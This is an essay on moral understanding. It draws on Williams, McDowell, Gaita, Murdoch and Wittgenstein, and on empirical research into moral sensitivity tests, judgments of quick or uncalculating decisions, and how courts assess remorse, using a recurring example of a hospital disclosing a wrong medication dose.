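Williams later described a related feeling he called agent-regret. A lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own will feel something that no bystander feels. People will rightly try to comfort him, but they would have doubts about a driver who was comforted too easily.

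A utilitarian could object that regret about the best available act is wasted, or at most a useful habit. Williams offers an answer in his view that politicians sometimes have to do disagreeable things, and that only those who are reluctant to do them when they are necessary are likely to refrain when they aren't. Similarly, hospital staff who feel nothing about breaking one confidence may look less hard for a way to avoid breaking the next. This makes regret valuable, but it doesn't show that a person who lacks it has failed to understand anything. She might know exactly what the woman lost and be too tired to feel regret.

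Levy connects these feelings more closely with understanding. He thinks regret reveals the character of what we have done, and remorse is a way of understanding the wrong we have done to another person. In his view, an apology brings the wrongdoer and the victim to a shared understanding of the act. That explains why it matters who the nurse apologises to. If she tells only her manager how bad she feels, the woman in the next bed still doesn't know that anyone recognises what she lost.

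This is hard to reconcile with McDowell's view that a virtuous person's other reasons are silenced, since a reason that no longer counts would leave nothing to regret. His view is most plausible for temptations. A man who goes to comfort his friend shouldn't spend the evening regretting the party he missed. The view is much less plausible for another person's claim, such as the woman's claim to privacy. McDowell says in a note that sometimes no way of acting is satisfactory and people can only make the best of a bad job. He could accept regret in those cases, but he would then have to allow that a claim can be outweighed without being silenced.

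### Measuring what people notice

In the 1970s a recall coordinator at Ford reviewed reports that the company's Pinto caught fire when hit from behind. He saw photographs of a burnt-out Pinto in which several people had died, and he voted against a recall. He later wrote that concern for people's safety had kept waking him at night when he was new to the job, but had gradually faded. *Taking the First Step Toward a Moral Action* (Jordan, 2007) uses his story to introduce a review of attempts to measure what people notice.

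James Rest, who developed the Defining Issues Test, called this capacity moral sensitivity. He defined it as awareness of how our actions affect other people and what we could do instead. It was the first of his four components of moral action, followed by judgment, motivation and character. Jordan notes that researchers had studied judgment far more than the other three, although it explained only about 10 to 15% of the variation in people's moral behaviour.

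Rest and Muriel Bebeau designed a test for dental students. The students observe a conversation between a dentist and a patient, take over the dentist's role, and answer questions about what they would recommend and why. The conversation contains several unlabeled ethical problems. Scorers then check which issues each student noticed, such as whether the patient understands the state of his teeth and whether he can afford the treatment.

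Third-year students did better than first-years. Among the first-years, scores correlated with scores on the Defining Issues Test at 0.51, where 1 would be a perfect match. Among the third-years, the correlation was only 0.24, too weak to distinguish from chance. This suggests that a student can rank considerations well when somebody else lists them and still overlook them in the surgery.

The dental students knew they were taking a test of ethical sensitivity, which must have made them look harder. Rebecca Ann Lind and her colleagues avoided this by telling people they wanted opinions about television news. They showed each person a report on a hit-and-run accident, then interviewed them about it. On average, people mentioned about half of the story's general features, but only 3.63 of the 11 ethical issues in how the journalists had reported it. They mentioned fewer than two of the six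 groups those issues affected. Some viewers may have noticed more than they mentioned, since nobody had asked them about ethics. But people are also unlikely to act on an ethical problem that they notice but don't think worth mentioning.

Training doesn't always help. When Philip Hebert and his colleagues asked medical students to list the ethical issues in a case, second-years found the most and third-years found no more than first-years. Each year's students listed more technical issues than the year below. Perhaps clinical work had taught the third-years to look at something else, though they may have been less observant from the start. In a Finnish study, 22% of students scored lower after a course in professional ethics than before it.

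An easier method is to ask people how sensitive they are. For *A perspective on moral sensitivity*, dental students and orthodontists rated themselves on a seven-point scale. Self-ratings may measure how much people care about ethics, but they are a poor way to find out what people miss, because people are unaware of what they didn't notice.

In the tests that use scenarios, someone has to decide in advance what there is to notice. For the dental test, the list of issues came from the profession's code of ethics and a panel of experts. A student who saw a real problem that the experts had overlooked would get no marks for it.

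### Who are "we"?

A test of moral sensitivity may reward agreement with the people who wrote it. In 1961 Donald Oken surveyed doctors at a Chicago hospital, and about 90% said they preferred not to tell patients they had cancer. If those doctors had written such a test, it would probably have rewarded students for withholding the diagnosis. A student who thought the patients ought to know would have seemed tactless. When other researchers repeated the survey in the late 1970s, 97% of doctors preferred to tell patients.

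McDowell's use of Wittgenstein can seem to make this problem worse. If going on correctly depends on shared responses, the student looks like the pupil who writes 1004 while everybody else writes 1002. But unlike the pupil, who can't point to anything in our practice with numbers that favours 1004, the student could appeal to what her teachers already do. They let patients decide whether to have an operation, and she could ask how anyone can decide that without knowing what is wrong with them. McDowell observes that there is no sharp line between realising what one's outlook already required and changing it. He also leaves open whether a whole outlook is the right one.

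In *Vision and Choice in Morality* (1956), Murdoch argued that people sometimes disagree morally because they have different concepts and so see different things, not because they choose differently given the same facts. The American philosopher Cora Diamond takes a similar view in *Eating Meat and Eating People* (1978). She argues that philosophers who defend animals by comparing their capacities with ours miss what matters, which is that people can see an animal as a fellow creature. She quotes George Orwell's account of the Spanish Civil War. Orwell had gone to Spain to shoot fascists, but he couldn't fire at one who ran past half-dressed, holding up his trousers with both hands.

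A comrade next to Orwell might have seen the same man and fired. We couldn't tell from his shot whether he had failed to see a fellow human being or had seen one who was carrying a message that would get his and Orwell's friends killed.

We could ask the comrade why Orwell held back. McDowell thinks someone can appreciate what it is like to be inside a way of thinking without sharing it, if it is close enough to their own. If the comrade can say what the trousers changed for Orwell, and why that didn't change enough for him, he probably understands the situation differently. If all he can say is that Orwell lost his nerve, he may well be missing something. Reformers often pass this test easily because they grew up with the view they reject. The medical student in 1961 could have explained very well why her teachers kept quiet. The test isn't conclusive, because people can learn to describe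 a view that means nothing to them, just as the hedge fund manager could explain the wrong he gave no weight to.

Each side usually also has an explanation of why the other is wrong, which we can check. M blamed her first view of D on jealousy, and her friends could say whether she had been jealous. Someone who preferred the old M could claim that she had become too lenient, but he would have to show that she now overlooked faults in other people too. Some doctors believed that a diagnosis of cancer would crush their patients, and the patients could have confirmed or denied this.

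Those patients were hardly part of the "we" whose responses counted, just as Jim wasn't for Huck's neighbours. Levy argues that to wrong someone is to deny their authority to criticise us. If that is right, a group that has never listened to the people its decisions harm should not use its own agreement as the standard. Listening to them won't settle everything, since people can get used to bad treatment and defend it. The doctor who wants to tell the patient's son about the wrong dose would leave the decision to the son. Before the nurse concludes that this doctor doesn't understand, she could still ask him what he would say if the patient found out and was angry. If he would explain himself to the patient, and could imagine her answer changing his mind, he and the nurse disagree about how to respect her. If he would take her anger to the son as well, he isn't treating her as someone with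 the authority to criticise him.

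## How do tone, timing and occasion count?

People can agree that someone deserves respect and still fail to show it when speaking to that person. The Australian philosopher Raimond Gaita noticed this in the 1960s, while working in a psychiatric hospital as a university student. Doctors had judged the patients on his ward incurable. Their friends and families had stopped visiting, and staff often treated them brutishly. A few psychiatrists worked devotedly to help the patients and spoke of their inalienable dignity, and some of the nurses despised these psychiatrists for it.

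One day a nun visited the ward. Gaita found her lively but otherwise unremarkable until she began talking to the patients. The way she spoke and moved, and her facial expressions, made him see that he and the psychiatrists had been condescending. They had all sincerely said that the patients were their equals, but Gaita concluded that "in our hearts we did not believe this".

Cordner (2026) says in *Raimond Gaita's Nun and Unconditional Love* that this episode lies behind nearly everything Gaita has written in moral philosophy. It is a hard case for anyone who judges understanding by decisions and reasons, because the psychiatrists had the right verdict and a good reason for it, and they noticed needs that their colleagues ignored. Wynn (2009) says in *The Moral Philosophy of Raimond Gaita and Some Questions of Method* that the psychiatrists had the right theory but failed to act it out.

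Gaita doesn't report what the nun said. In *Gaita On Recognizing The Human*, Hertzberg (2011) suggests that she stood out because her manner took no effort. The doctors were perhaps trying to treat the patients as equals, whereas it never seems to have occurred to her that they might be anything else. The phrase "treat someone as an equal" itself hints that the person may not quite be one. Hertzberg thinks she may have shown anger or frustration more openly than the staff did, and doesn't imagine her as endlessly sweet.

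Gaita says that the purity of the nun's love convinced him of what it revealed, and that he has no independent justification to offer. He rejects the natural objection that she must have seen something in the patients that we should be able to describe without mentioning her. Wynn defends him by pointing out that Gaita first learned that someone could relate to these patients as equals, and the best proof of such a possibility is an example.

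Gaita also came to think that this was the right way to relate to them, and Wynn doesn't think any argument leads from the first claim to the second. He suggests that anything capable of such a relationship has a special importance, and that a stone or a dog isn't capable of it. But we know this about stones from what they are like, without having watched anyone try. So some facts about the patients probably matter more than Gaita allows, such as the fact that condescension could humiliate them.

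### Having something to say

Gaita holds that two people can say the same sentence about a moral matter when only one of them has "something to say". Suppose a surgeon once operated on the wrong knee and took a week to tell the patient. Now retired, he tells some students that the worst part of a mistake is the week before you admit it. If a student repeats the sentence at a party, she may be just as sincere, and the sentence is just as true, but nobody has much reason to listen to her. If someone asks what the surgeon did that week, she can't answer, and she has never had to live by what she is saying.

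In *Good and Evil* (1991), Gaita says that Socrates wanted people to speak "out of what they had made of themselves" (discussed in *Gaita (5)*), and that their sincere opinions were worthless without discipline of thought and character. The philosopher Robert Sparrow has used Gaita's ideas to argue that machines cannot be moral.

Someone can understand a moral situation without having this kind of authority. If the surgeon had never told his patient, he might know better than anyone what silence does to a doctor, and his students could still resent a lecture on honesty from him. Levy, drawing on Gaita, argues that the wrongs we have done to others can limit our understanding as well as our authority.

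In *The Claim of Reason* (1979), the American philosopher Stanley Cavell argues that a moral argument can succeed even if the two sides don't end up agreeing. It matters who is speaking partly because, when we ask someone "How can you do that?", we want to know what position he is taking responsibility for and whether we can respect it. Suppose the patient who received the wrong dose asks why the hospital took so long to tell her. The nurse says, "I was afraid of how you'd take it, and I should have come sooner." The manager says, "We have a strong commitment to openness." The patient may stay angry with the nurse, but she knows what the nurse is answering for, while the manager hasn't taken responsibility for anything.

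Gaita also thinks that faults such as sentimentality and glibness can be ways of being wrong, and not just causes of error. In science, we can separate the fault from the error. If a chemist is too fond of her theory, that may explain why she misread a result, but we can check the result without discussing her feelings. Wynn quotes Gaita's contrasting example of a woman who thinks she must bury her dog in a dog cemetery, put up a monument and light a candle every year. She has no false beliefs about what dogs can do, but she speaks poetically about people and dogs sharing a common fate. Gaita thinks the sentimentality is what is wrong with her thinking, so it would make no sense to say, "I don't care whether she's sentimental, I want to know whether she's right."

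Someone could reply that she falsely believes a dog's death matters as much as a person's. But she needn't believe that. She may only be making too much of the dog's death, and it is hard to say how much is too much without using words like "sentimental" and "callous". Glibness is often easier to explain without such words. If the manager tells the patient about the dose and adds a moment later that everyone makes mistakes, what he says is true, but he hasn't stopped to consider what the mistake might mean to her.

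A hard-headed psychiatrist could have called the nun sentimental, and this is difficult for Gaita to answer because he has ruled out any justification that doesn't depend on her love. His best reply is probably that sentimental people attend to their own feelings, whereas the nun attended to the patients. That is a good distinction, but to apply it we have to look at what each person notices and responds to, rather than rely on how loving they seem.

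### Imponderable evidence

Wittgenstein called the evidence of glance, gesture and tone "imponderable". We can be sure a colleague is truly sorry without being able to say what convinced us or to convince anyone else. Guter (2023), in *Music as Knowledge of Human Beings*, describes this knowledge of people as a skill and compares it to understanding music. A teacher may help a pianist without giving her a rule, by telling her to play a phrase as if it were a reply to the one before. This helps only if the pianist already knows what a reply sounds like.

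Sorgiovanni (2020), in *Wittgenstein on the Constitutive Uncertainty of the Mental*, gives the rule of thumb that a rushed apology is usually not sincere. But the speaker might be nervous, distracted or late for something, and no list of exceptions would be complete. McDowell thought the same about rules for kindness. Sorgiovanni compares an experienced judge of people with an art critic who starts with rules about brushwork and colour and, after looking at many paintings, can see at a glance who painted them. Wittgenstein thought that some people can learn to judge others this way, through experience and the occasional tip. For example, an older nurse might tell a junior doctor to watch a patient's hands when the patient says she is fine.

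Boncompagni (2018), in *Immediacy and Experience in Wittgenstein's Notion of "Imponderable Evidence"*, calls the understanding these judgments give us immediate but fallible. The judgments are also hard to correct. Two people can see the same apology and disagree about whether it was sincere without either having made a mistake in reasoning, and they have no proof to settle it as they would in arithmetic.

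This could become an excuse for trusting any strong impression. Wittgenstein suggests a partial check when he says that people who are better judges of others generally make better predictions. If the nurse thinks a colleague's remorse was faked, she should expect him to be just as careless next month, and she can find out whether he is.

The listener's own attitude matters too. In *Did He Love?*, Kronqvist (2026) revisits Hertzberg's example of a widow who looks back on her marriage and doesn't know what to make of the evidence that her husband loved her. Kronqvist asks what her uncertainty reveals about the attitude she seems unable to take towards him and their life together. Similarly, a patient who no longer trusts the hospital may hear every apology as calculated, even a sincere one.

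### The wrong moment, the wrong person

Someone can say a true thing in a good tone on the wrong occasion. Suppose a surgeon tells a patient about a mistake while she is still coming round from the anaesthetic. He can write in her notes that he told her, but she can't take it in or ask about it. Or suppose a manager tells a man's family, on the day he dies, that the hospital will learn from what happened. That may be true, and the family may be glad to hear it in a year, but on that day it sounds as if his death has been useful.

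The surgeon could also tell the wrong person. He might tell the patient's son while she is asleep, because the son is easier to talk to.

Another mistake is to use a moral remark to show off. Suppose a consultant announces at the staff meeting that he, for one, could never hide the truth from a patient, while the nurse who drew up the wrong dose sits opposite him. The philosophers Justin Tosi and Brandon Warmke call this "moral grandstanding". The consultant may know exactly why the patient should hear about the dose and also want the others to admire him. But he has either failed to notice how his remark affects the nurse or decided that it doesn't matter.

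Occasion is easier to discuss than tone because people can usually give reasons for it. If we ask the surgeon why he didn't wait until the afternoon, he owes us an answer, and we can judge it as we would any other reason. He would also have to explain a delay, since waiting until the patient is awake is considerate but waiting until she has gone home is not. Choosing when to speak and to whom is part of deciding what to do about the patient's claim, so these choices bear directly on what Dishaw thinks moral understanding is mainly about.

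### The same words to the patient

Suppose any one of five staff members could have told the patient about the dose, and each would have used the same words in the same room on the same afternoon: "We gave you the wrong dose. It did you no harm. We should have told you at the time, and I'm sorry."

The nurse sits down, says this and waits. She seems to think the patient may have something to say. Behaving this way is a good sign that she understands the situation, although she could have learned it in a training course.

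The consultant says it with one hand on the door. He sounds as if he were apologising for a late lunch, and his posture suggests that he considers the matter closed. But an emergency may have called him away, and his haste means very little if he comes back an hour later and asks whether she has any questions.

The junior doctor bursts into tears, and the patient ends up comforting him. He clearly thinks the mistake was serious, and the consultant may not think so. But the conversation is now about the junior doctor's guilt. He may not have been able to help crying. It would be more worrying if he told his colleagues afterwards how kind the patient had been and never wondered how she felt.

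The manager treats the patient as entitled to the facts in what he says, but he says it in the slow, bright voice people use with small children, as if she might not cope with the facts. Gaita noticed something similar in the psychiatrists, and like them, the manager would probably be hurt if anyone pointed it out.

The lawyer reads the words from a card in a flat voice. He may be protecting the hospital, or he may be afraid of saying something clumsy to someone the hospital has already let down. If the patient asks a question, protecting the hospital becomes the more likely explanation if he reads out the same sentence again, and fear of being clumsy does if he puts the card down and tries to answer her.

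The five apologies would read the same in a transcript. In most of these cases, the speaker's tone makes us suspicious, and the best way to test that suspicion is to watch what he does next.

### Part of understanding, or only evidence of it?

Wynn gives an example that suggests manner is part of understanding. Two people have lost a friend, and they describe the loss in the same words, however long they talk about it. We may still think one of them recognises more truly what the loss amounts to, because of what she feels. If so, no further fact would help the other, since he could already state everything she can.

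Gaita's view of moral understanding implies the same thing. *Evil* (2023) explains that he sees it as an orientation that affects everything a person thinks, does and feels, rather than a piece of knowledge like knowing that Paris is the largest city in France. In a passage that *Gaita 3* (2023) quotes, he says that someone can come to understand evil more deeply without better understanding the reasons against doing it. Hills's six abilities all involve reasons, so they might not reflect this difference in depth. Cavell similarly says that I have to acknowledge your pain as well as know about it, which means responding to it in some way. If I don't, my failure may be a kind of coldness rather than a gap in my knowledge.

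Aldrin Salskov and Strammer (2026), in *Of Nuns, Saints and Samaritans*, go further, arguing that the biblical Samaritan's goodness lies in how he responds and not in what he does. In the parable, a priest and a Levite walk past a wounded man, and a Samaritan stops to help. The philosopher Martin Gustafsson had imagined a more relatable Samaritan who worries about getting home late, finds the wounded man unpleasant, curses his luck and helps anyway. Aldrin Salskov and Strammer think this Samaritan's help is half-hearted because he is moved by more than the wounded man's need.

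They then imagine a Samaritan who can't help at all. The last time he tried to help someone, that person died, so he is afraid to touch the injured man. He also has no money and sees nobody he could ask for help. He leaves in despair and grieves for the man, on and off, for the rest of his life. They think he responds just as lovingly as the Samaritan in the Bible.

This example is persuasive about love, but it doesn't support the claim that outward manner is part of understanding. The wounded man would have seen a third traveller walk away. If the grieving Samaritan understood what the man's suffering meant, his understanding didn't depend on how he looked to anyone else.

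Understanding and manner can also change independently. The mother-in-law in Murdoch's example behaved beautifully towards her son's wife both before and after she learned to see her justly, so her understanding changed while her manner stayed the same. If a stroke paralyses half of a doctor's face and flattens her voice, her manner changes, but she understands her patients' claims no less than she did the day before. Hertzberg also points out that the same way of treating a patient can look like respect or like belittling, depending on what we compare it with. The psychiatrists looked respectful beside their brutish colleagues and condescending beside the nun. Her arrival changed what Gaita could see in them without reducing their understanding. All this suggests that manner is evidence and needs interpreting like any other evidence.

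Both arguments are good, and they seem to conflict because "manner" covers two things. One is how a person sounds and looks, such as a warm voice or a steady gaze. This is at most a symptom of understanding, and a stroke or a long shift can remove it. The other is how the person treats the listener while speaking, such as whether the nurse leaves time for an answer, slows down when she notices that the patient is frightened, and talks to the patient rather than to her son. These are ways of acting on the patient's claim to the truth, and someone who could never do any of them would hardly have understood that claim. The second kind of manner is therefore a criterion of understanding, though other signs can override it.

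The doctor who has had a stroke can still wait for an answer, so that case is not a counterexample. Murdoch's example of the mother-in-law is not one either, because Murdoch deliberately removed every occasion on which the woman's new view might have made a difference.

It is harder to say what the psychiatrists lacked. They may have understood the patients' claims on them but never learned to talk to people in such a state. We could find out by seeing how they reacted to the nun. Gaita recognised his own condescension as soon as he saw her, which suggests that he already understood a good deal. A colleague who had watched the same visit and seen only a cheerful woman chatting would have lacked understanding as well as skill.

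### Can people fake it?

In *Treating the Sceptic with Genuine Expression of Feeling*, Zamuner imagines running into Robert, a friend he fell out with years ago, at a conference. Zamuner doesn't want their colleagues to notice the rift, so he greets Robert warmly, and anyone watching would think he was glad to see him. A manager could put on a caring manner in the same way.

Zamuner, drawing on Wittgenstein, answers that we need evidence to say that someone is pretending, just as we do to say that he is sincere. In Zamuner's example, Tom seems cheerful, but a friend has heard that he is getting divorced and is deeply depressed, and knows him well enough to recognise signs of strain. If we could never learn anything from people's behaviour, we could not have discovered that they sometimes pretend. This is a good reply to someone who doubts every expression of feeling, but the patient can't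 use it to tell whether the apology she has just heard is real.

People can fake reasons too, since the lawyer can give the nurse's reason without meaning it. A caring manner may be harder to fake for long. To keep it up, the manager would have to notice when the patient was confused, know what would insult her, and choose his moments well. That would require him to understand a good deal about what respecting her involves, even if he didn't care about it. A long and successful performance may therefore be better evidence of what he understands than of whether he deserves credit for it.

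### Whose manner counts?

A more serious objection is that people find it easier to recognise feeling in those who resemble them. Gaita describes a woman who had recently lost a child and was watching a documentary about Vietnamese mothers whose children had died in the bombing. At first she felt they shared her grief. Then she said, "But it is different for them. They can simply have more." Gaita thinks racists put other people's inner lives in inverted commas, so that they see those people's grief as only "grief".

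Hertzberg adds that this doesn't require a racist theory. Someone who sincerely rejects racism might still be unmoved by the grief of mothers in the slums of Rio de Janeiro, or in her own country, only because their lives seem remote from hers. Expressing their grief more intensely wouldn't help, since the problem is how she hears it. She may be quite certain that they feel less than she does, and if her evidence is imponderable, nobody can ask her to set it out.

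A preference for people with "something to say" could also favour those who say it well, though it need not. Gaita was deeply impressed by the nun without reporting a word she said. But a hospital meeting isn't much like the ward. The consultant speaks in finished sentences and expects people to listen, while a porter who has sat up with frightened patients for twenty years may say only that it isn't right. The others misjudge both men if they mistake the consultant's fluency for depth.

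People whose expression is unusual are most at risk of being misjudged. An autistic doctor may speak in a level voice and avoid a patient's eyes because eye contact makes it harder to think about what the patient is saying. The sociologist Damian Milton has called this kind of misunderstanding a "double empathy problem", because each side has trouble reading the other. Glover (2003), in *Towards Humanism in Psychiatry*, considers two explanations of why some psychiatric patients seem strange. One is that they have trouble sending and reading everyday signals, which people can learn to do. He mentions evidence that some mothers with postnatal depression bond much better with their babies after a massage class that also teaches them to read a baby's body language. The other explanation is that a patient's inner life may be very different from ours, which raises deeper difficulties.

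A stranger usually can't tell which explanation is right. If the autistic doctor's only difficulty is with signals, the patient can't tell from his level voice whether he understands her. She would learn more from whether he answers her question, and a colleague who knows how he usually speaks would be a better judge than either of them. The patients on Gaita's ward must often have looked and sounded strange, and the staff, unlike the nun, made the mistake of treating them as if there were little there to respect.

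These objections show that manner is a bad reason to conclude that someone understands nothing, but they don't show that we should ignore it. A cold tone is a reason to ask another question. Researchers can measure how often people's impressions are accurate.

### Judging a letter

We also judge moral testimony in writing, where we can't see a face or hear a voice. Gaita's readers never met the nun, and they trust his account partly because he admits that her behaviour revealed his own condescension as well as other people's. If he had claimed that he and the nun were the only people on the ward who weren't condescending, many readers would have trusted him less.

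Suppose the patient hears about the dose by letter. One letter might be as vague as the report of "a medication event". Another might describe plainly what happened, mention that she may want to know why nobody told her, and end with the nurse's direct number and the hours the nurse is at her desk. The second letter is better for the same reason the nurse's visit was: it leaves room for the patient to reply. Timing counts too, because the same letter would look very different if it arrived the day after a journalist phoned the hospital.

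So the kind of manner most closely tied to understanding doesn't need a face or a voice. Letters also protect the autistic doctor from being misread because of his eyes or his tone, though they disadvantage people who write badly or in a second language. The patient also can't be sure who wrote the letter she received. If the lawyer drafted the second letter and the nurse only signed it, its tact is evidence about the lawyer's understanding.

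## How reliably do people and courts judge moral understanding?

When someone apologises to the patient for the wrong dose, she has to rely on signs to judge whether he understands what the hospital did to her. Psychologists can find out which signs people use by describing two people who differ in one respect and asking participants to rate them. Finding out whether the signs are accurate is harder, because researchers need an independent way of knowing what someone is like. Most of this research is about character, trustworthiness or remorse, so it bears on understanding only indirectly.

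### Quick decisions

People pay attention to how long someone takes to decide. In *How Quick Decisions Illuminate Moral Character*, Critcher, Inbar and Pizarro (2012) gave 119 people in Berkeley, California, a story about two men who each found a wallet full of cash in a shop's car park. Justin decided quickly, and Nate only after long deliberation. Some participants read that both men handed the wallet in, and others read that both kept the money. Everyone then rated both men's moral principles and standards.

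Participants thought better of Justin than of Nate when the men returned the wallets, and worse of Justin than of Nate when the men kept the money. Critcher and colleagues don't report standardised effect sizes, but their test statistics imply that speed shifted the ratings in each direction by about one standard deviation of the gap between each participant's two ratings. That is a large effect, but participants read about the men side by side, which must have made the difference in speed hard to miss.

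In the second experiment, 553 undergraduates read about Pamela, a poor mother whose wealthy employer shows an interest in her son that makes her suspicious. He offers to triple her salary if she lets him adopt the boy. Each student read one version, in which Pamela accepted or refused after either three seconds or three days. Students judged her about half a standard deviation more harshly if she accepted quickly than if she accepted slowly. They judged her about a fifth of a standard deviation better if she refused quickly than if she refused slowly, but a gap at least that large would turn up by chance about 9% of the time even if speed made no difference. The evidence that people assign extra blame for quick bad decisions is therefore stronger than the evidence that they give extra credit for quick good ones.

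Critcher and colleagues compare a decision to a tug-of-war, which ends quickly if one side is much stronger. Students who read that Pamela refused at once thought she was more certain, and that her wish to protect her son outweighed her wish for money by a wider margin. These inferences statistically accounted for much of the effect of speed on their judgments of her character.

But they are inferences about what Pamela wanted, not about what she understood. Nate may have known exactly why he ought to return the wallet and still spent an hour wishing he could keep it.

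In hard cases, hesitation can be a sign of awareness. The wallet experiment is compatible with this. Nate had nothing difficult to work out, so temptation is the natural explanation for his delay. Critcher and colleagues say their account doesn't cover true dilemmas, where it is unclear what is right. They also accept that someone may decide quickly because he hasn't understood the decision, or slowly because he doesn't immediately see its moral implications.

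However, observers may not make this allowance. Philip Tetlock and colleagues (2000) described a hospital director who could either pay for a sick boy's transplant or buy hospital equipment. They found that people judged him more harshly for deliberating at length, whichever he chose. Critcher and colleagues found the opposite when they gave 181 students the version in which he lets the boy die. Students rated how far he deserved punishment or rejection on a nine-point scale, giving him 4.15 if he decided quickly and 3.39 if he decided slowly. In another version, students compared a quick director with a slow one. Refusing the transplant quickly lowered the rating of a director's character by almost a point, and granting it quickly raised the rating by about a quarter of a point.

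The equipment might have saved other children, and a director who chose the transplant at once may not have thought about them. Students still rated him slightly higher. Perhaps they thought the right answer was obvious, or hadn't thought about the other children either. An observer who misses a complication is likely to mistake someone else's pause for temptation. Critcher and colleagues similarly note that people who have thought about abortion for years may be unfairly suspicious of someone who needs time to form a view.

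### Helping without asking the cost

People also notice whether someone asks how much he will have to give up before he agrees to do a good deed. Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015), in *Cooperate without looking*, offer a theoretical model of why this matters. To illustrate, suppose that nine favours out of ten take an hour and the tenth takes a weekend. A friend who always asks first can do the nine short favours and refuse the long one, whereas a friend who agrees without asking will do all ten, so she is the one to rely on for the long favour.

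Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, tested this in two economic-game experiments. Participants first decided whether to pay to help someone else. In one experiment they could choose whether to see the exact cost before deciding, and in the other the researchers recorded how long they took to decide. Participants then played a trust game, in which one player decides how much money to give another, the experimenters multiply that amount, and the second player decides how much to return.

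In both experiments, people who helped without calculating won more trust than people who calculated first, and they were in fact more trustworthy. Jordan and colleagues also found that people were more likely to help without calculating when others could see how they decided. If people can do this for show, it should become a less reliable sign of trustworthiness once they know it impresses others, although it was still informative in these experiments.

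One of these results, from Jordan and colleagues' study, later failed to replicate. The original result came from 735 participants, and a new test with 1,826 found no statistically significant effect. The new test was part of *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, 2024), which repeated 26 online experiments, testing only one result from each paper. The researchers used bets by 162 social scientists to select 24 of the experiments and picked the other two, including Jordan and colleagues', at random.

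The project covered experiments that compared treatments, and the main treatment that Jordan and colleagues varied was whether other people could see how someone decided. The failed result was therefore probably the claim that people calculate less when others are watching. If so, the project did not test the claim that uncalculating helpers actually are more trustworthy. Holzmeister and colleagues warn that the outcome for one result may not apply to the rest of a paper.

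Other evidence suggests that observers overrate this sign. Capraro and Kuilder (2015), in *To know or not to know?*, ran an online experiment with 1,088 participants. Some could either give themselves and a stranger 20 cents each, or take 30 cents and leave the stranger 10. They knew which option was fair and which was selfish, but could choose whether to see the amounts before deciding. About 90% looked. Observers overestimated by 23 percentage points the share of those who looked who would choose the selfish option. The people who looked were no more selfish than people whom the researchers had simply told the amounts.

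In a second experiment, Capraro and Kuilder asked 213 people how much they usually try to find out before deciding whether to do things like lend a friend money. People who said they try to find out more gave a stranger less of a ten-cent sum, and observers on average predicted this. But the habit explained only about 3% of the variation in giving, and 26% of observers expected such people to give more.

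Capraro and Kuilder suggest that people in the first experiment may have felt bad about looking and made up for it by being fair. A simpler possible explanation is that the amounts included what the stranger would get, which a considerate person has reason to check. Before telling a patient about a mistake, a nurse might ask "will this go on my record?" out of concern for herself, or "is she well enough to hear this today?" out of concern for the patient. Either question causes a delay, and a colleague who knew only that she had asked for more information could easily misjudge her motive.

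People seem to be right to prefer generosity that can't be strategic. In Gambetta and Przepiorka's *Natural and Strategic Generosity as Signals of Trustworthiness* (2014), participants split some money with another person before playing a trust game. Only some knew when they split the money that their choice might matter later. Generous participants gained more trust when they had not known about the later game and could not lie about what they had given. Those who had been stingy tended to lie about it when they could, and then proved untrustworthy.

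A link between quick decisions and generosity doesn't show that hurrying people makes them more generous. The *Registered replication report* on an earlier study by Rand, Greene and Nowak found overall results consistent with time pressure having no effect on cooperation. People under time pressure contributed about 10 percentage points more to a common pot only when the analysis excluded people who had missed the time limit or answered too soon. The people left in each group may have differed from the start.

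### Remorse in court

Judges and jurors often have to assess remorse, which Levy regards as a way of understanding the wrong we have done to someone. In many countries a judge can shorten a sentence for remorse, and in an American capital trial it can affect whether the defendant is sentenced to death.

David Riggins was taking an antipsychotic drug and asked to stop before his murder trial in Nevada. The trial judge refused, and the jury convicted him and sentenced him to death. In *Riggins v. Nevada* (1992), the US Supreme Court reversed the decision. Justice Anthony Kennedy, who agreed with the result, wrote that whoever passes sentence must try to "know the heart and mind of the offender". He worried that such drugs could stop a defendant from showing remorse.

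Susan Bandes, an American legal scholar, reviewed the research in *Remorse and Criminal Justice* (2016) and found no evidence that people can assess remorse accurately in a courtroom. This is partly because researchers have nothing to check the assessments against. Lying is easier to study because an experimenter can tell some participants to lie and others to be honest. When Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined more than 200 reports on lying in 2006, they found that people correctly distinguished lies from truths 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during “Small Talk” with Strangers* reports that people similarly failed to tell from a casual conversation who would cooperate.

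Genuine and faked remorse may still look different. Leanne ten Brinke and colleagues (2012) filmed people describing their own real wrongdoing with either genuine or faked remorse. Going through the films frame by frame, they found that those who were faking showed a wider range of emotions and moved between them more abruptly. But a juror can't replay a defendant's face in slow motion, and may see him only from across the room, sitting silently beside his lawyer.

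Rocksheng Zhong and colleagues (2014) interviewed judges in Connecticut and found that the judges disagreed widely about which behaviour indicates remorse. One judge might see a bowed head as remorse, while another might see it as a refusal to face the victim.

Cultural differences make such misreadings more likely. In some Aboriginal Australian communities, people avoid looking directly at someone in authority as a sign of respect, and a long silence before answering is normal. A judge who doesn't know this may think a defendant is evasive or indifferent. The linguist Diana Eades has described how Aboriginal people sometimes answer "yes" to a question from someone in authority whether or not they agree with it. So if a defendant says "yes" when a lawyer asks "You're sorry for what you did, aren't you?", the answer may be weak evidence of remorse.

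Illness and medication can have similar effects. Parkinson's disease can make a face almost expressionless, and so can some antipsychotic drugs. An autistic defendant runs the same risk as the autistic doctor with the level voice. In a 2002 article on children who seemed remorseless, Martha Grace Duncan argues that courts expect children to show remorse in ways that many of them can't. A child may joke or fall asleep after doing something terrible because he can't yet bear to think about it.

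Observers also bring expectations about race. George Bridges and Sara Steen (1998) studied 233 reports by probation officers on young offenders in a western American state. The officers tended to explain black offenders' crimes by their attitudes and personality, such as a lack of remorse, and white offenders' crimes by their circumstances. The officers had seen more of the offenders than people usually see in a courtroom, so seeing more of a defendant doesn't remove this problem.

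Observers can read someone's distress accurately and still misjudge remorse, which Bandes points out they often confuse with shame. An ashamed person feels that he is a bad person and may want to hide, whereas a remorseful person is concerned about what he did to somebody else. The hanging head that observers like to see fits shame at least as well as remorse. June Tangney and colleagues (2014) followed several hundred inmates of an American jail after their release. Those prone to guilt about their behaviour were less likely to reoffend. The effects of shame were mixed, partly because some ashamed people blamed others and went on to commit more crimes.

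An innocent defendant has nothing to feel remorse for. Jurors who have wrongly convicted him will see a man who won't admit what he did, and they may punish him more severely for it.

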